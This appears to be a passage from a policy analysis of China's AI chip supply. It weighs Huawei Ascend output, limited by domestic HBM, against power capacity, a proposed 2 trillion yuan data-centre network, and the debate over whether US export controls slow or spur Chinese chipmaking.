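Epoch AI's estimate for the next building at Horinger implies that each 950DT needs about 1.8 kilowatts. If every Ascend 950 needed that much, the 990,000 chips Huawei could make in a year without foreign memory would need about 1.8 gigawatts (GW). China generates about 1,200 GW on average, and its developers have already set dates for roughly 20 GW of new data centres.

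If developers completed those 20 GW over four years, they would add 5 GW a year. Filling that would take about 2.8 million Ascend 950s a year, nearly three times Huawei's output at level 3. If only half the capacity were for AI, power would become the limit once output reached about 1.4 million chips a year, and until then more power stations would add no computing.

Z.ai's 1 GW site, which Tom's Hardware reports is only partly switched on, would need over 550,000 Ascend 950DTs to use its full capacity, at 1.8 kilowatts each. That is more than twice the number Huawei can make in 2026 with Chinese HBM.

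Matching Colossus 2 would be difficult for the same reason. It would take about 1.9 million Ascend 910Cs and 3 GW, or 2.9 million 950DTs and 5 GW. China could supply either amount of electricity. But 1.9 million is about twice the number of 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026, and making 2.9 million 950DTs would take 12 years at China's 2026 rate of HBM production.

Cheaper electricity does little to change this. According to Trivium China, local governments have cut power bills by up to half for some large data centres, after technology companies complained about the running costs of Chinese chips. At the price in Ulanqab, electricity for one 950DT costs about 5,600 yuan a year before cooling, while the chip costs more than 250,000 yuan. Halving the bill for four years would save less than 5% of the chip's price.

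Trivium argues that China could "slingshot ahead" if its chip production grows before the United States solves its power problems. This is a more careful argument than the claim that power can replace chips. Power would be a great advantage if chips became plentiful. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, one year's output of Chinese chips would need 42 to 63 GW at the 950DT's efficiency. Even if newer chips did three times as much computing per watt, they would need 14 to 21 GW, nearly as much as all of China's data centres have today. China could probably add that capacity faster than the United States could.

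Trivium's argument is weak on timing. If power shortages left half of Nvidia's 2026 output unused, the other half would still have 13 times the computing power of Huawei's output. The shortages would have to keep about 96% of Nvidia's output idle to bring the two level. American data centres also get more computing from each megawatt, so a given shortage of electricity hurts them less. For China to surge ahead before 2030, its chip production would have to beat even the optimistic forecasts while American construction almost stopped.

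### Is there enough hardware for the 2 trillion yuan plan?

China is drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites and connect them into one grid by 2028. Government bonds would fund much of the plan, and Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips.

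The Chinese plan comes to about $59 billion a year, while American companies are setting aside roughly $725 billion for AI in 2026. But the Chinese figure leaves out private spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and building costs less in China.

The annual 400 billion yuan is still a lot compared with the supply of Chinese chips. If half of it went on AI chips, and 80% of that on Chinese ones, the network would have 160 billion yuan a year for Chinese chips. All the Ascends that Huawei could make in 2026 without foreign memory would cost about 120 billion yuan at September prices. The plan could therefore use up Huawei's whole output at level 3 with money to spare, leaving no Ascends for ByteDance, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

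At those prices, 160 billion yuan a year would buy 640,000 Ascend 950DTs, if Huawei could make that many. Over five years that would be 3.2 million chips, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, only slightly more than Colossus 2 has now. Better chips would raise the total in later years, so this is a pessimistic estimate of the network's eventual size, but it shows that money isn't the main constraint.

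The 80% target is more realistic for this network than for the country as a whole. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* cites an estimate that Chinese suppliers will meet about 76% of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030. A state network could reach 80% sooner by taking priority over private buyers. But this would only move Chinese chips from one owner to another, and ByteDance would probably make better use of them than a half-empty provincial centre would.

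The 2028 date for connecting the grid is also ambitious. Linking existing sites by then seems possible, because cables and switches are easier to get than AI chips, but filling many new sites with Chinese chips looks much less likely. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, has warned that data centres built too far ahead of demand could stand idle. The plan is still a draft, so Beijing could slow it, relax the target or count more ordinary equipment as core technology.

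### What do export controls achieve?

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the controls are working and the gap is growing. In the most generous scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, its computing output would equal 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The middle scenario assumes half as many chips, which would put Huawei at 1% of Nvidia's output in 2027.

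McGuire underestimated how many chips Huawei could ship but was about right on its share of computing power. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is twice McGuire's middle estimate and slightly above the generous one. But many of those chips contained foreign dies or memory, and Epoch AI's figure for 2026 still puts Huawei's computing power below 4% of Nvidia's.

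Blablová and Rahman looked at a longer period and found that the gap had instead narrowed. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but only three times as fast in 2025. The memory speed of Chinese chips was also improving faster. The two accounts are consistent because Huawei narrowed the gap with a chip that contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, while its next chip, which relies more on Chinese factories, has a lower 8-bit peak. The earlier progress showed design skill at level 2, but it didn't show how well China would do at level 3.

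The opposing argument is that controls help create the Chinese chip industry they are meant to prevent. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* describes a cycle in which restrictions guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers, and the profits pay for research. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in making the controls look futile, but a good deal of evidence supports its claim about customers. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 55% in 2025 to 34% in the first half of 2026. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's third-quarter profit rose by 123.4% and that Chinese customers provided 90.8% of its revenue. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also complained that American policy handed a $50 billion market to Huawei.

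Whether more sales lead to more capability is less certain. SMIC's factories are nearly full and HBM is scarce, so more demand can't produce many more chips right away. Higher profits can pay for new factories, but controls restrict some of the machines those factories need. Controls may increase capability most in software, where Chinese labs can improve CANN without importing anything, and in chip stacking, where Huawei can still buy many of the tools.

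It is also hard to know how much of this industry China would have built without American controls. Beijing named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 plan for AI, five years before the main American restrictions on AI chips. It has since banned foreign chips from state-funded data centres and held back imports that Washington allowed. Chinese policy therefore created some of the protected market for domestic chips. American controls probably made that policy more urgent and led private firms, which had preferred Nvidia, to help carry it out.

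Much of the disagreement is about timing. The production estimates strongly support the view that controls will limit Chinese computing power until at least 2030. They provide little evidence about 2035, when Chinese toolmakers may have replaced much of the equipment that factories now import. Controls could reduce China's computing power this decade and still strengthen its chip industry in the next.

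McGuire calculated that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. The 600,000 H200s held in Hong Kong in November have more computing power than Huawei could produce in a year without foreign memory. Washington has to weigh the immediate help that delivering them would give Chinese labs against the fact that those labs would have less reason to spend the next year fixing CANN, Huawei's AI chip software.
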